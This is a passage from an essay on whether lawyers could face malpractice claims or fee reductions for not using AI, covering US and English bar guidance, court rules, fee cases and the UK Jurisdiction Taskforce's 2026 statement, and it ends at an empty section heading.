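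Even if AI were conclusively shown to improve legal work on average, that would not prove that a particular lawyer was careless to do without it. The averages in these studies combine tasks on which AI helped a lot with tasks on which it made no difference, like the nondisclosure agreement, and people whose work improved with people whose work got worse. A lawyer who writes excellent briefs may be right not to let a chatbot revise them, even though most of the lawyer's colleagues would be wrong to make the same choice.

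A jury would also have to judge a lawyer by the AI tools available at the time. In Vals's November results, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, completed 7.1% of Harvey's tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, completed 16.3%. A lawyer who tried the September model on a complicated deal and gave up on it could have been quite reasonable, whatever the November model could do. An expert witness would need to say what the tools available then could probably have done with the lawyer's documents, and whether a competent lawyer would have trusted the result.

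## Whether lawyers may charge for hours AI could have saved

A client who thinks a lawyer should have used AI can dispute the bill instead of suing for malpractice, as in Furman's example of thousands of hours billed for tasks that AI could have done in "30 seconds". Disputing the bill avoids the hardest parts of a malpractice claim. But as of December 2026, no American court seems to have cut a fee because a lawyer didn't use AI, and Furman's example leaves out most of the cost of AI-assisted work.

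### Two kinds of fee dispute

In the simpler kind of dispute, a client challenges their own lawyer's bill. New York's Rule 1.5 forbids excessive fees, meaning those that would leave a reasonable lawyer with a "definite and firm conviction" that they are too high. Its factors include the difficulty of the work, the result, the fee other local lawyers charge, and "the time and labor required". The word "required" helps Furman's client, since a lawyer can spend 2,000 hours on a job that required 300.

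In New York's arbitration program for fee disputes, the lawyer has to prove that the fee was reasonable. But the program generally covers amounts from $1,000 to $50,000, so a dispute over thousands of hours would usually go to court. A client also has reason to object promptly, because a New York court may find that a client who keeps a bill for a reasonable time without objecting has accepted it. The lawyer then doesn't have to prove that the fee was reasonable.

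The other kind of dispute arises when a court decides how much of the winner's legal costs the loser must pay. Americans normally pay their own lawyers, win or lose. Crowell & Moring's *4 Tips For Using AI To Max Fee Awards* explains that New York makes exceptions where a contract, a statute or a court rule provides for them, and that such clauses are common in commercial leases. The court then usually applies a formula called the lodestar:

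fee = reasonable hours × reasonable hourly rate

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin (2026) describes a fee award as the hours the lawyers worked multiplied by a reasonable rate, but judges leave out hours they consider excessive or unnecessary. If a lawyer claims 100 hours at $400 an hour and the judge considers 30 unnecessary, the award falls from $40,000 to $28,000. Lawyers who challenge a fee because AI could have saved time are mainly arguing that some of the hours were unnecessary.

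The two kinds of dispute are connected because the US Supreme Court said in *Hensley v. Eckerhart* (1983) that lawyers can't charge an opponent for hours they could not properly charge their own client. In *Arbor Hill* (2008), the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Furman, also told judges setting hourly rates to keep in mind a reasonable, paying client, who "wishes to spend the minimum necessary to litigate the case effectively". The same thinking could apply to hours. If paying clients start to insist on the savings from AI, a judge has less reason to make a losing opponent pay for work done without it.

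*Krävde AI-rabatt på advokatnotan* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi have told their law firms that bills should shrink as AI takes over routine work.

### From an Ontario judge to the bar associations

A Canadian judge used the argument more than seven years before Furman did. In *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.* (2018), a personal injury case, the winning defendants asked the court to make the plaintiff pay their legal costs, as losing parties in Ontario usually must, at least in part. Justice Whitten of the Ontario Superior Court cut the amount. He questioned a charge for legal research, among other items, and wrote that if the lawyers had used AI sources, "no doubt counsel's preparation time would have been significantly reduced".

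The judge in *Cass* can't have meant anything like ChatGPT, which was four years away. AI for lawyers then mostly meant research services that used machine learning to find relevant cases. The lawyers' failure to use AI was only one of his reasons, so the decision is weak authority for cutting a bill on that ground alone. As a Canadian ruling, it also doesn't bind American judges. But the lawyers did lose money partly because they had not used AI, as in Furman's example, though on a smaller scale.

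The New York State Bar Association's task force introduced the idea in New York in its April 2024 report. It wrote that if AI tools would make a lawyer's work substantially more efficient, using or failing to use them may be a factor in deciding whether the fee was reasonable. Furman made a very similar point 21 months later. Unlike the report's warning about competence, this point applies even if the tools would not make the work more accurate. But the task force made the use of AI only one possible factor and did not say how much weight it should have.

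The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published that July, dealt mostly with lawyers who do use AI. A lawyer who bills by the hour must bill for the time actually spent. If it takes 15 minutes to give an AI tool the information for a draft, the lawyer may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours it would have taken to write the draft without AI. Lawyers also generally can't charge a client for learning to use a tool they will use for other clients too, unless the client asked for that particular tool and agreed to pay for the learning.

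A separate ABA task force reached a similar conclusion about hourly bills. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI raises billing questions for US lawyers* (2024) reports that the task force thought AI could make a brief much quicker to write, even including the time a lawyer spends checking all the citations. It also thought a lawyer who had promised to bill by the hour might break the rules by profiting from the time saved.

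Opinion 512's position on fixed fees was more controversial. The committee said that if AI lets a lawyer finish much faster, it may be unreasonable to charge the same fixed fee as before. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* (2024) welcomed most of the opinion but thought it "misfires" on fees. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* accepted the limits on hourly bills but found the limits on fixed fees "potentially troubling". Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers, who have less reason to buy them if they must pass all the savings on to clients.

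Virginia's state bar disagreed with the ABA in Legal Ethics Opinion 1901 (2025). It reasoned that time is only one factor in a reasonable fee, alongside the lawyer's skill, the difficulty of the work and its value to the client. A lawyer who uses AI to finish faster may therefore be able to charge the same fixed fee. This seems the better view, because a client who agrees to pay $5,000 for a contract is paying for the document however long it takes, and the lawyer bears the loss if it takes longer than expected. But this view doesn't allow a lawyer who bills by the hour to charge for hours nobody worked.

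State bars continued to address billing in 2026. The State Bar of California's *Agenda Item 6.3* treats general-purpose AI as overhead, like office rent, which lawyers must cover out of their fees. Lawyers may pass on AI costs incurred for a particular client's matter, but Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* says they can't add a profit without the client's informed written consent. Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing* reports that Alabama's state bar encouraged lawyers to use AI and told them to be open with clients about it to avoid inflating their bills.

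On 31 October 2026 the New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved new AI guidelines, including one on fees and expenses. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that lawyers are not to bill clients for time AI saved them or time spent learning a new AI tool. Captain Compliance's *NYSBA AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026) says that lawyers can still charge for checking the tool's output, and that the document is guidance and does not amend the rules of conduct.

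The rule against billing for time saved by AI is less of a change than it sounds. If AI cuts a ten-hour task to two hours, a lawyer who bills for ten is charging for eight hours they didn't work, which was already improper. The lawyer may still ask for a higher hourly rate, which some clients may accept if the total is lower. The rule also doesn't cover the lawyer in Furman's example, who actually worked the thousands of hours. The 2024 report's remark about failing to use AI is more useful to that lawyer's client.

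### What courts have decided

The day before the New York vote, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, ruled on a legal bill that AI had supposedly made too high. McHugh (2026) wrote the opinion, *Flux Drive Inc. v. Rong*. Flux Drive and several other plaintiffs had accused people of stealing trade secrets for a Chinese manufacturer. The Colorado court had no jurisdiction over an Illinois couple and their partnership, so they got out of the case, and a Colorado statute required the plaintiffs to pay the couple's and partnership's legal fees. The trial judge awarded their full first request, $114,663, and later most of a second. The $183,000 in Law360's *10th Circ. Backs Fee Award In Trade Secret Fight* is presumably the total.

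The plaintiffs argued that the defense lawyers' bill should have been lower because they had used AI. The defendants replied that their lawyers had checked all the AI-assisted research, and that Flux Drive could not identify one inflated time entry or unnecessary task. The three judges agreed with the defendants. According to Colliander, they accepted that AI can reduce the hours a case needs and therefore the fee. But lawyers have to verify the cases they cite, and whoever says a bill is inflated has to prove it, and Flux Drive had offered no evidence.

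The judges in *Flux Drive* rejected this particular argument but did not say that AI is irrelevant to a fee, so a party with better evidence might win. The lawyers in that case had used AI. Challenging the fees of lawyers who had refused to use it would be harder in one respect, because there would be no record of how long AI took on the same files.

An English judge had reached a similar result earlier in the year. Lee (2026), in *AI and Legal Costs*, reports that a party asked the Patents Court to reduce the other side's budget for disclosure, the English equivalent of discovery, because AI should make it cheaper. Mr Justice Richards refused to reduce it for that reason. The argument failed even though a budget covers future work and the judge did not have to assess past work in hindsight. Lawyers who make this argument will therefore probably need figures for the particular documents,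 not just a general belief that AI saves money.

Another English case, *Foster and Hitchens v Wargrave on Thames Housing Association* (2026), concerned whether a winning party can recover the cost of AI. Two tenants in their seventies, who could not afford a lawyer, borrowed money to pay £124 a month for an AI research tool. They had spent £1,488 over a year by the time they won their appeal against a possession order. The High Court made the housing association pay for the subscription, but substantially reduced the amount the tenants claimed for their own time. The court treated AI as a legitimate expense but did not make its use compulsory.

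Judges cut fees for inefficiency even when no one mentions AI. The Ninth Circuit (2026) upheld a decision to halve a fee of $9,661.11 in a disability benefits case. The lawyer had billed 30.7 hours for work that included a long and irrelevant account of the medical evidence, and had been able to paste in much of the brief from an earlier appeal for the same client. A judge who won't award the full fee for pasted text could reason the same way about text that an AI tool could have drafted, but someone would first have to show what the tool would have produced, whereas the judge in the disability case could look at the earlier brief.

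New York's state courts do the same. Eilender, Kissane and colleagues (2026) report in *Contractual Attorneys’ Fees Reduced For Block Billing, Apparent Inefficiencies* that Justice Melissa Crane reduced the fees in a contract case in April 2026. Block billing means putting several tasks into one time entry. It would be a particular problem in a dispute about AI, because nobody could tell how many of the hours went to research that software might have done and how many to a client meeting.

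### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a firm bills a client for 2,000 hours at $600 an hour, mostly for document review and legal research, for a total of $1.2 million. With AI, the firm could have done the same work for $200,000, with $180,000 for 300 hours of checking at the same rate and $20,000 for software. The client says the firm charged $1 million too much.

Nearly everything depends on the 300 hours. The total with AI is $600 times the hours of checking, plus $20,000:

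| Hours of checking | Total with AI | Saving on the $1.2 million bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $1,180,000 (98%) |
| 300 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 (83%) |
| 1,000 | $620,000 | $580,000 (48%) |
| 1,500 | $920,000 | $280,000 (23%) |
| about 1,967 | $1,200,000 | $0 |

The "30 seconds" argument describes the top row, in which no lawyer reads the tool's output. After *Mata* and *Park*, no lawyer could responsibly work that way in court. But even if checking the output took 1,000 hours, half as long as the original job, the firm would still have charged Furman's client $580,000 more than necessary.

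Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer in Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that the more efficient AI makes a lawyer, the more the lawyer has to verify by hand, so the net value is "often negligible". On that view, most work would fall near the bottom of the table. He reasons from AI's flaws and lawyers' duties to the court and did not time lawyers at work. The students in Schwarcz's 2024 trial saved time overall, and up to 37% on some tasks. A 37% saving here would leave 1,260 hours and a total of $776,000. But the students didn't have to answer to a judge for their citations, so they may have checked less than a lawyer would.

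Checking time also varies greatly with the task, because a lawyer can check a document review by reading a sample but has to check all of a brief. Reading the 2,399 emails in one sample in *Da Silva Moore* would take about 40 hours at a minute each. A client therefore has a much better argument against the hours billed for a huge document review than against those billed for an appeal brief.

The other assumptions matter less. If only senior lawyers at $900 an hour could do the checking, 300 hours would cost $270,000, bringing the total to $290,000. If the $20,000 paid for a general subscription, the firm would have to cover it under California's guidance, and the client would owe $180,000.

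In the example, under a rule against billing for saved time, the firm earns $180,000 for its time if it uses AI and $1.2 million if it doesn't. The rule protects clients from dishonest bills, but on its own it rewards hourly lawyers for avoiding AI. Furman's example matters because, unless clients shop around, someone has to be willing to question the honest bill for 2,000 hours.

### Why a fee claim could succeed first

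The client with the $1.2 million bill may have won the case. A win would rule out a malpractice claim based on the outcome, but the client could still complain that the work cost too much. In a fee dispute, the client also doesn't have to retry the original case, often the most expensive part of suing a lawyer.

Professional custom is also less of an obstacle. The customary fee is one of the factors in Rule 1.5, but it does not decide whether a fee is reasonable the way custom usually decides whether a lawyer was careless. Judges also know a lot about how long legal work takes, and they regularly set fees without hearing an expert.

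A judge can also reduce a fee without finding that the lawyer did anything shameful. When courts set the fee a loser must pay, they often take off a percentage, and the US Supreme Court said in *Fox v. Vice* (2011) that the goal is "rough justice", not a perfect audit. A judge who thinks AI would have saved some of the time, but can't say how much, might take off 15%, which would be $180,000 in the invented example. A judge hearing a malpractice claim can't compromise in this way, because the lawyer either met the standard of care or didn't.

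Mercedes received a similar warning in the United States in 2020 about its discovery costs, after it refused to use technology-assisted review (TAR). A judge could give the same warning to a winning party that refused to use generative AI and then asked its opponent to pay its costs.

The client would still need evidence, as *Flux Drive* shows. The best evidence would probably be a test in which an expert gives the same documents to a tool that was available at the time and records how long the tool took, how long a lawyer needed to check its output, and what the tool missed. A chatbot's estimate of how long the work should have taken would not be enough. In 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, a colleague of Furman's, dismissed a law firm's use of ChatGPT to support its hourly rates as "utterly and unusually unpersuasive".

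### How a lawyer could defend the hours

Many clients don't pay by the hour. A lawyer who charges a fixed fee for a will, or a third of an injury settlement, doesn't have to justify thousands of billed hours. The client could still argue that the fee is excessive, and Opinion 512 would sometimes support that argument, but Virginia's answer is strong when the client knew the price from the start. Furman's example is mainly a problem for firms that bill large companies by the hour, and those companies are the clients best able to negotiate a discount in advance.

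Some clients forbid AI, or allow it only with permission. California's guidance says lawyers must follow such instructions, and a client who gave them can hardly complain about the extra hours. The question is harder when a client insists on AI. Law360's *Attys Urged To Challenge Clients Who Demand AI Research* reports that a federal judge in Connecticut, at a sanctions hearing, urged lawyers to push back on such demands because the technology "aims to please" and can misstate the law. A lawyer who follows that advice should probably tell the client what manual research will cost, since a client who has agreed to the price has little basis to dispute the bill.

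Confidentiality can justify some manual work, especially if a court order restricts who may see the documents, but it's a weaker excuse for 2,000 hours of manual work. If a lawyer never looked for a tool with proper confidentiality terms and never asked the client to consent to one, a judge may suspect that confidentiality wasn't the real reason for doing the work by hand.

The most serious difficulty is avoiding hindsight. A large case can run for years, and the bill may include research from 2023, when GPT-4 was new, as well as a document review from late 2026. As in a malpractice case, a court would have to consider the tools available at the time, and the firm could also argue that those tools might have failed, forcing it to redo the work by hand. Both points will protect most of the older hours, but they give much less protection to a firm that starts a large document review now without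 considering AI at all.

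## Rules, claims and legal opinion since the remark

In the eleven months after Furman's remark, courts and bar associations published a lot about lawyers and AI. Most of it allows lawyers to use AI and explains how to check it, but does not tell them to use it. The strongest support for Furman came from England, where a taskforce chaired by a senior judge concluded in July that a professional could be negligent for not using AI.

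### New York's courts allow AI

New York's state courts had started work on AI well before Furman spoke. Bad Faith's *What New York actually decided about AI in legal practice* reports that Chief Administrative Judge Joseph Zayas set up an advisory committee in April 2024. In October 2025 the committee produced an interim policy for judges and court staff, with mandatory training. Furman's complaint about judges with their heads in the sand therefore fits the state courts less well than the federal courts, where he sits. Only a minority of the federal judges surveyed that December recalled any official training on AI.

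On 25 March 2026, ten weeks after Furman's panel, New York's court administrators added Part 161 to their rules, effective 1 June. The rule lets lawyers use AI to prepare papers for the state courts and doesn't require them to disclose it. According to the New York Unified Court System's notice *Effective June 1, 2026* (2026), lawyers who use AI must check the paper carefully and make sure for themselves that nothing in it, such as a case or a statute, is "fabricated or fictitious".

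Most of that duty is not new. Part 161 builds on an existing rule against frivolous arguments and on Rule 3.3, which forbids lawyers from making false statements to a court. In January, before Part 161 existed, a New York appellate court sanctioned the lawyer in *LeTennier* for fabricated citations. The permission is more useful, because a cautious lawyer might once have worried that the state courts would disapprove of AI itself, and since June that has been a poor reason to avoid it.

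Individual judges may still write their own AI rules for their courtrooms, adopt the model rule in Part 161, or add nothing. If a judge bans AI drafting, the ban is a complete answer to a client who asks why the lawyer didn't use AI for a brief in that court. The same answer wouldn't work for research the judge never sees, or for a brief to another judge who allows AI drafting. An expert witness describing what New York lawyers ordinarily do would have to account for these differences.

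Lawyers can't have a duty to use a technology until they are permitted to use it, because obeying a ban isn't negligent. But the duty may not follow for years, if ever. Judge Peck approved technology-assisted review (TAR) in 2012 and still refused to order its use four years later. Under Part 161, generative AI in New York's state courts is roughly where TAR was in 2012.

The rule also adds to the work and risk of using AI. In its notice, the court system warns that one AI-generated falsehood in a filing can lead to sanctions, an order to pay the other side's fees, or discipline. It also suggests that lawyers consider similar checks on their work for depositions (sworn questioning before trial), because that material often ends up in court papers. As more of a lawyer's work needs such checks, AI saves less time and not using it becomes easier to defend.

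The courts followed the rule with a guide for lawyers in October. The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) reports that the courts use the guide to repeat their position on disclosure and to tell lawyers to verify every citation and document that they have done so. Such records would mainly protect lawyers whom a judge suspects of carelessness. They could also provide evidence of how long checking takes, which hardly anyone has measured. Both fee disputes and malpractice claims may depend on that evidence.

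### California rewrites its guidance

California's state bar replaced its 2023 guidance in the spring. According to Wilson Elser's summary, the new version allows AI to assist lawyers but not to displace their duties, including competence, confidentiality, supervision and candor. Daily Journal's *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (2026) likewise describes the guidance as emphasizing lawyers' responsibility for their own professional judgment.

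The bar also proposed changes to the conduct rules, which have more force than guidance. It took public comments in May, and its ethics committee approved a revised version on 12 June. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision raised the threshold for a confidentiality violation and broadened the competence requirements. The bar scheduled another round of comment for 6 August. California's Supreme Court must still approve any change to the rules.

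The revision that raises the threshold for confidentiality violations would make AI less risky to use, which would weaken one of the better excuses for refusing it. The revision that broadens the duty of competence could simply require lawyers to understand more about the tools they have chosen. It would support Furman's prediction only if the duty also covered tools they hadn't chosen.

California lawyers are already less free to ignore AI than New York lawyers are. In 2021 California adopted the American Bar Association's comment on technology, which, unlike New York's version, also covers tools a lawyer doesn't use. A California lawyer who has never looked into AI may therefore already be breaching the duty of competence.

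### Malpractice claims by May 2026

Clients do not yet appear to be suing lawyers for failing to use AI. Eileen Garczynski, who surveys malpractice claims every year and advises an American Bar Association committee on lawyers' liability, was compiling her 2026 figures in May. She had found a "huge uptick" in claims related to AI, but she told New England Biz Law Update, for its article *Experts foresee possible legal malpractice risk for those who eschew AI*, that "no one is seeing cases" over a failure to use it.

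This is the best evidence available on claims in the spring, and it comes from someone whose job is to look for them. Christopher Hart, a Boston lawyer who practices in data protection and AI, also knew of no such claim. The article gives no figures for the uptick.

There are reasons not to read too much into the absence of non-use claims. Clients in New York generally have three years to sue a lawyer for malpractice, and longer if the lawyer is still working on the same matter. A client harmed by work done in the week of Furman's panel could sue in 2029. A claim might also not mention AI at first. If a lawyer misses an important precedent, the client will complain of poor research, as Rosemary Smith did in California in the 1970s. AI may come up only when an expert explains how easily the lawyer could have found the case, and an insurer might record the claim as an ordinary research error.

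Hart nevertheless expects these claims, saying "it's not a question of whether; it's a question of when". He thinks none has appeared because there is no standard of care for using AI, which is slightly overstated. The standard is the ordinary skill of the profession, but practice is not settled enough for anyone to testify about how it applies to AI.

He compares AI with email, which lawyers once treated as optional and now can't do without. For example, he says, lawyers need email to file electronically and receive court notices. But the courts created that need by moving their procedures online, and lawyers had to follow whether or not email made them better lawyers. No court requires lawyers to use AI to file a brief, so AI would have to become indispensable in some other, slower way.

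Brian Lamoureux, who serves on the Rhode Island Supreme Court's committee on AI, makes a different objection to the comparison. He regards AI as high-risk, whereas email and online research were low-risk. He thinks reports of lawyers getting into trouble have created an "atmosphere of reluctance". That reluctance can sustain itself, because not using AI remains ordinary practice as long as many competent lawyers avoid it. Lamoureux also expects clients to find it very hard to prove that using a particular tool in a particular way would have changed the result.

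### Judges and bar committees urging restraint

Like Furman, a federal judge in Connecticut gave lawyers informal advice about AI in 2026. At a sanctions hearing in June, the judge urged lawyers to resist clients' demands for AI research.

The two judges disagree less than it seems. The Connecticut judge was worried about clients who want AI research in place of a lawyer's, and a lawyer can resist that while still using AI to find a starting point. The warning has about as little legal weight as Furman's remark, but a lawyer accused of negligence for not using AI could cite it to show that at least one federal judge, having seen what went wrong in a real case, thought skepticism was the responsible attitude.

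In August a committee of the New York City Bar Association concluded that AI tools "may assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional legal judgment", according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The committee wanted a national framework written into the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most states base their own rules.

Few people who want lawyers to use AI would dispute the committee's sentence. Furman spoke of lawyers who "incorporate" AI, not of AI replacing them. But a rule against substitution limits how far a duty to use AI could go. The duty could require a lawyer to use AI for a search or a first draft, but not to accept the result. A client whose lawyer considered an AI answer and reasonably rejected it would have no grounds for complaint.

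### The English taskforce

The most thorough treatment of Furman's idea in 2026 came from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that promotes English law for technology business and publishes long "legal statements" on how existing law applies to new inventions. According to 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*, the taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. Two other senior judges are members.

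According to Lavy, Munden and colleagues in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, six barristers wrote the July 2026 statement in consultation with eight other experts. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* dates the project to December 2024, more than a year before Furman's panel, so the project was not a response to him. The drafters consulted the public in January and February 2026. Most of the 130-page final version is about harm that AI causes, for example when a hospital's diagnostic software is defective. The passage on professionals who fail to use AI is short, but it attracted much of the legal press's attention.

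The taskforce's test is whether "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism" ought to have used AI "in that context". Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes the passage and the two kinds of evidence that would decide the question: any regulation or guidance from the profession's own bodies, and expert testimony about what competent people in the field do.

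The reference to rank and specialism addresses a weakness in Furman's version, which mentioned no field or type of lawyer. Under the English test, a court would compare a junior solicitor in a small town with other junior solicitors in similar practice, not with a partner at a firm that has its own AI department. (A solicitor is an English lawyer who deals directly with clients and prepares their cases.) The words "in that context" narrow the test further, so nobody could establish a general duty to use AI, only a duty to use it for a particular task at a particular time.

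The taskforce regards AI in a professional's hands as a tool, and says the question of whether to use it is "no different from that which arises in respect of any other tool". Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* adds that, in the taskforce's view, reasonable care changes over time, because scientific advances can lead people to expect a technique that was once rare. If that is right, no new law is necessary. Lawyers couldn't argue that they had no duty to use AI because no rule mentioned it, nor could their clients argue that AI is so remarkable that everyone must use it.

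Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team had "deliberately avoided" giving an opinion on what the law should be. Unlike Furman, who made a prediction, the taskforce described the test a court would apply today. It did not say how many lawyers, if any, would fail that test.

### Three examples

The statement gives three examples of professionals who might be negligent for not using AI. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) and Browne Jacobson both describe them:

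| Professional | What the professional fails to do | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Use an AI system that identifies cancerous tumors | The system is extremely effective and available at a reasonable cost |
| Auditor | Use AI to help detect anomalies and fraud | The business has so many similar transactions that people could not review them individually |
| Solicitor in the Business and Property Courts | Advise the client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing documents | The volume of documents is large |

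The radiologist's case closely resembles that of the tugs without working radios. The device works, costs little, and prevents a serious loss. The auditor's case is stronger in one way, because without AI there would be no full review, not even a slower human one.

All three tasks involve searching a lot of material for something important, and software could do all three before ChatGPT existed. None involves writing a brief, advising on strategy or negotiating a deal, so the examples support Furman's prediction much better for document review than for the rest of a lawyer's work.

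The solicitor also has by far the lightest duty of the three. The radiologist and the auditor are at fault for not using AI, but the solicitor is at fault only for not telling the client that it "may wish to consider some form of AI assisted tool" (quoted in Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). A solicitor could comply with one paragraph in a letter. If the client preferred to pay for people to read everything, the solicitor would have done nothing wrong.

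The example is even easier to defend because it concerns the Business and Property Courts, which hear England's large commercial disputes. Under their disclosure rules, parties with more than 50,000 documents are already expected to explain why if they don't plan to use technology-assisted review (TAR). A solicitor there who never raises the subject with the client is neglecting something the court is likely to ask about. The same claim would be much harder to defend for a solicitor handling a boundary dispute in a county court.

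The example connects the two parts of Furman's remark, malpractice and fees. A client whose solicitor never mentioned AI might win the lawsuit and still have lost money. If manual review cost £500,000 and AI-assisted review would have cost £150,000, the client could claim the £350,000 difference, but it would have to show that it would have taken advice to use AI. Not every client could show this. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported during the consultation that some clients accept controlled use of AI in secure systems while others prefer to prohibit it.

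### How an English court might apply the test

English courts judge professionals by a rule from a 1957 medical case, *Bolam*. A professional is not negligent if a responsible body of people in the same field would have acted the same way, even if others would not. This resembles New York's rule in *Rosner* that a lawyer may choose among reasonable courses of action. Under *Bolam*, most solicitors could adopt AI without making the minority negligent, provided the minority was a responsible body.

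Under an exception from a 1997 case called *Bolitho*, a court can reject the view of a body of professionals if that view doesn't withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies this to the radiologist, who might have no defense if the reasons for not using an excellent AI system made no sense. But the firm expects *Bolam* to remain central.

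English judges have a better precedent than American ones for applying such an exception to lawyers. In *Edward Wong Finance v. Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some overseas territories, found a Hong Kong law firm negligent although it had followed the usual local practice. Solicitors there routinely paid for a property in exchange for a promise that the deeds would follow, and one seller's solicitor disappeared with the money. The judges thought the risk was obvious and the firm could easily have avoided it. A client suing over a lawyer's failure to use AI would want to argue the same about needless manual work. But avoiding AI also avoids some risks, whereas the Hong Kong practice offered the client little except convenience.

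The statement contains more warnings about using AI badly than about not using it. Mandagere lists six kinds of failure: adopting a system without adequate checks, understanding too little about how it works, keeping its use from the client, entering confidential information into an insecure system, inadequate testing, and lack of oversight. For instance, a solicitor who uses AI to assess a claim's chances of success without telling the client is probably in breach of duty.

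The taskforce's wording is also firmer about these failures. It thought that putting a client's secrets into an insecure system was "highly likely" to be a breach, and that a professional who exercises no oversight of AI output was "likely to be found negligent". It spoke only of a "possibility" when it discussed not using AI. Mills & Reeve report that the final statement puts more emphasis than the draft on checking the tools and their output, so the consultation made the document more demanding for lawyers who adopt AI.

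These standards can discourage a lawyer from starting to use AI, but they can also add pressure to use it. A small firm may reasonably conclude that it can't test a product properly or explain to clients how it works. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* makes the related point that "a polished output is not the same thing as a verified output". But if a firm has tested a tool and found that it works well, those results are evidence against the firm if it then doesn't use the tool on a suitable case.

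Clyde & Co note that clients may also find it difficult to prove what proper use of AI would have produced. The taskforce suggested that experts could run experiments, and that judges could be generous to a claimant if the defendant's own breach had made the evidence hard to obtain. The second suggestion helps most when a professional used AI but kept no record, because a professional who never used it would usually have had no record to keep.

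### The statement's authority

The statement is not binding. Mills & Reeve quote its warning that it "is not intended to be legal advice". A solicitor's client can't sue under it, and a judge can disagree with it.

The new statement may still carry more weight than a bar association's opinion. English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements, most notably its 2019 view that cryptocurrency can be property, which the High Court followed within weeks. Vos wrote the foreword to the new statement, and his seniority makes it hard for a lower court to dismiss. But the cryptocurrency question was purely legal, and judges could settle it by agreeing with the taskforce's reasoning. Whether a solicitor should have used AI is mostly a question of fact, so a judge who accepted the whole statement would still need to hear from experts about what competent solicitors were doing.

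Law firms read it with different degrees of alarm. Browne Jacobson suggested that the age of treating AI as an "optional extra" might be ending. Cripps' *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI* was calmer, saying that using AI will not generally be mandatory for the time being, and that a professional is unlikely to be negligent simply because AI existed and they didn't use it. Cripps' view is closer to the wording of the test, which asks about a particular professional and a particular task. DAC Beachcroft pointed out that the idea of negligent non-use was not new. The taskforce acknowledged that few cases about AI harm had reached the courts.

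The statement has no authority in New York. A lawyer could cite it to a court there as an example of careful reasoning from a related legal system, and the reasoning transfers well because both systems rely on expert evidence about professional practice. But that evidence would have to describe the practice of New York lawyers, which no English document can supply.

### Consent and disclosure in England

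In October, the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, published guidance that firms may need the client's consent to use AI in some situations (Rose, 2026, *Law Society*). This fits the taskforce's view that lawyers should be open with clients about AI. It also gives clients more control over whether AI is used, and a solicitor whose client has refused consent has a good defense to any later claim that the solicitor should have used it.

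At the end of the month the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the English civil courts, recommended that people declare to the court any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports. The recommendation, reported in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), is not a rule in force. New York's Part 161 requires no disclosure for any submission. The English caution is easier to understand for evidence than for legal argument, because a judge who can look up a cited case has no such way to check what a witness remembers, and the original account may be lost if AI rewrites it.

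These recommendations make it less likely that English lawyers will soon have a duty to use AI on witness evidence. They have little effect on document review, the taskforce's example for solicitors.

### The New York State Bar Association's October guidelines

Besides billing, the guidelines that the New York State Bar Association approved on 31 October 2026 cover competence, which bears on the other half of Furman's remark. The association's 2024 task force had already suggested that refusing to use helpful technology might be incompetent. According to Legal Dive's summary, the task force advised lawyers to consider AI to the extent that it makes them more effective, and to give clients the chance to make an informed decision about it. By late 2026 the tools were far better, so a stronger statement would have been easier to defend.

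The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) deals with competence first and at the greatest length. Commentary on competence takes up about 19 of its 96 pages. The title of Guideline 1A refers to competence in the "Use of AI Tools", which suggests a concern with how well lawyers use AI rather than whether they use it. The companion guideline, No. 1B, covers bias, reliability and "consequential uses".

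The association's stated aims also make it unlikely that the guidelines impose an outright duty to use AI. Katz (2026), in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*, reports that the association wanted to help lawyers avoid the unauthorized practice of law, keep legal decisions "in human hands", and reduce bias, all of which concern controlling AI. An instruction to every lawyer in the state to adopt AI would have been major news, but Law360 and Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* put billing in their headlines instead.

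A weaker expectation, that lawyers at least consider AI, would be consistent with the 2024 report and the American Bar Association's opinion of the same year. It would mainly affect lawyers who have never looked at the tools, because a client's expert could cite official guidance that those lawyers had ignored.

The guidelines also cover AI agents, which can take actions as well as write text. Guideline 9E covers "systems authorized to act" and is grouped with the guidelines on supervising junior lawyers, assistants and vendors. An agent that can file a document or send an email may save more time than a chatbot, but it gives the lawyer less chance to catch a mistake before it does damage. That is a reasonable ground for not using agents, even if a lawyer has no good reason to refuse to use AI for research.

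The committee recommended periodic updates, so the association can change its position on competence without starting over. But only the courts could turn that position into an enforceable duty.

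## What a client would have to prove today

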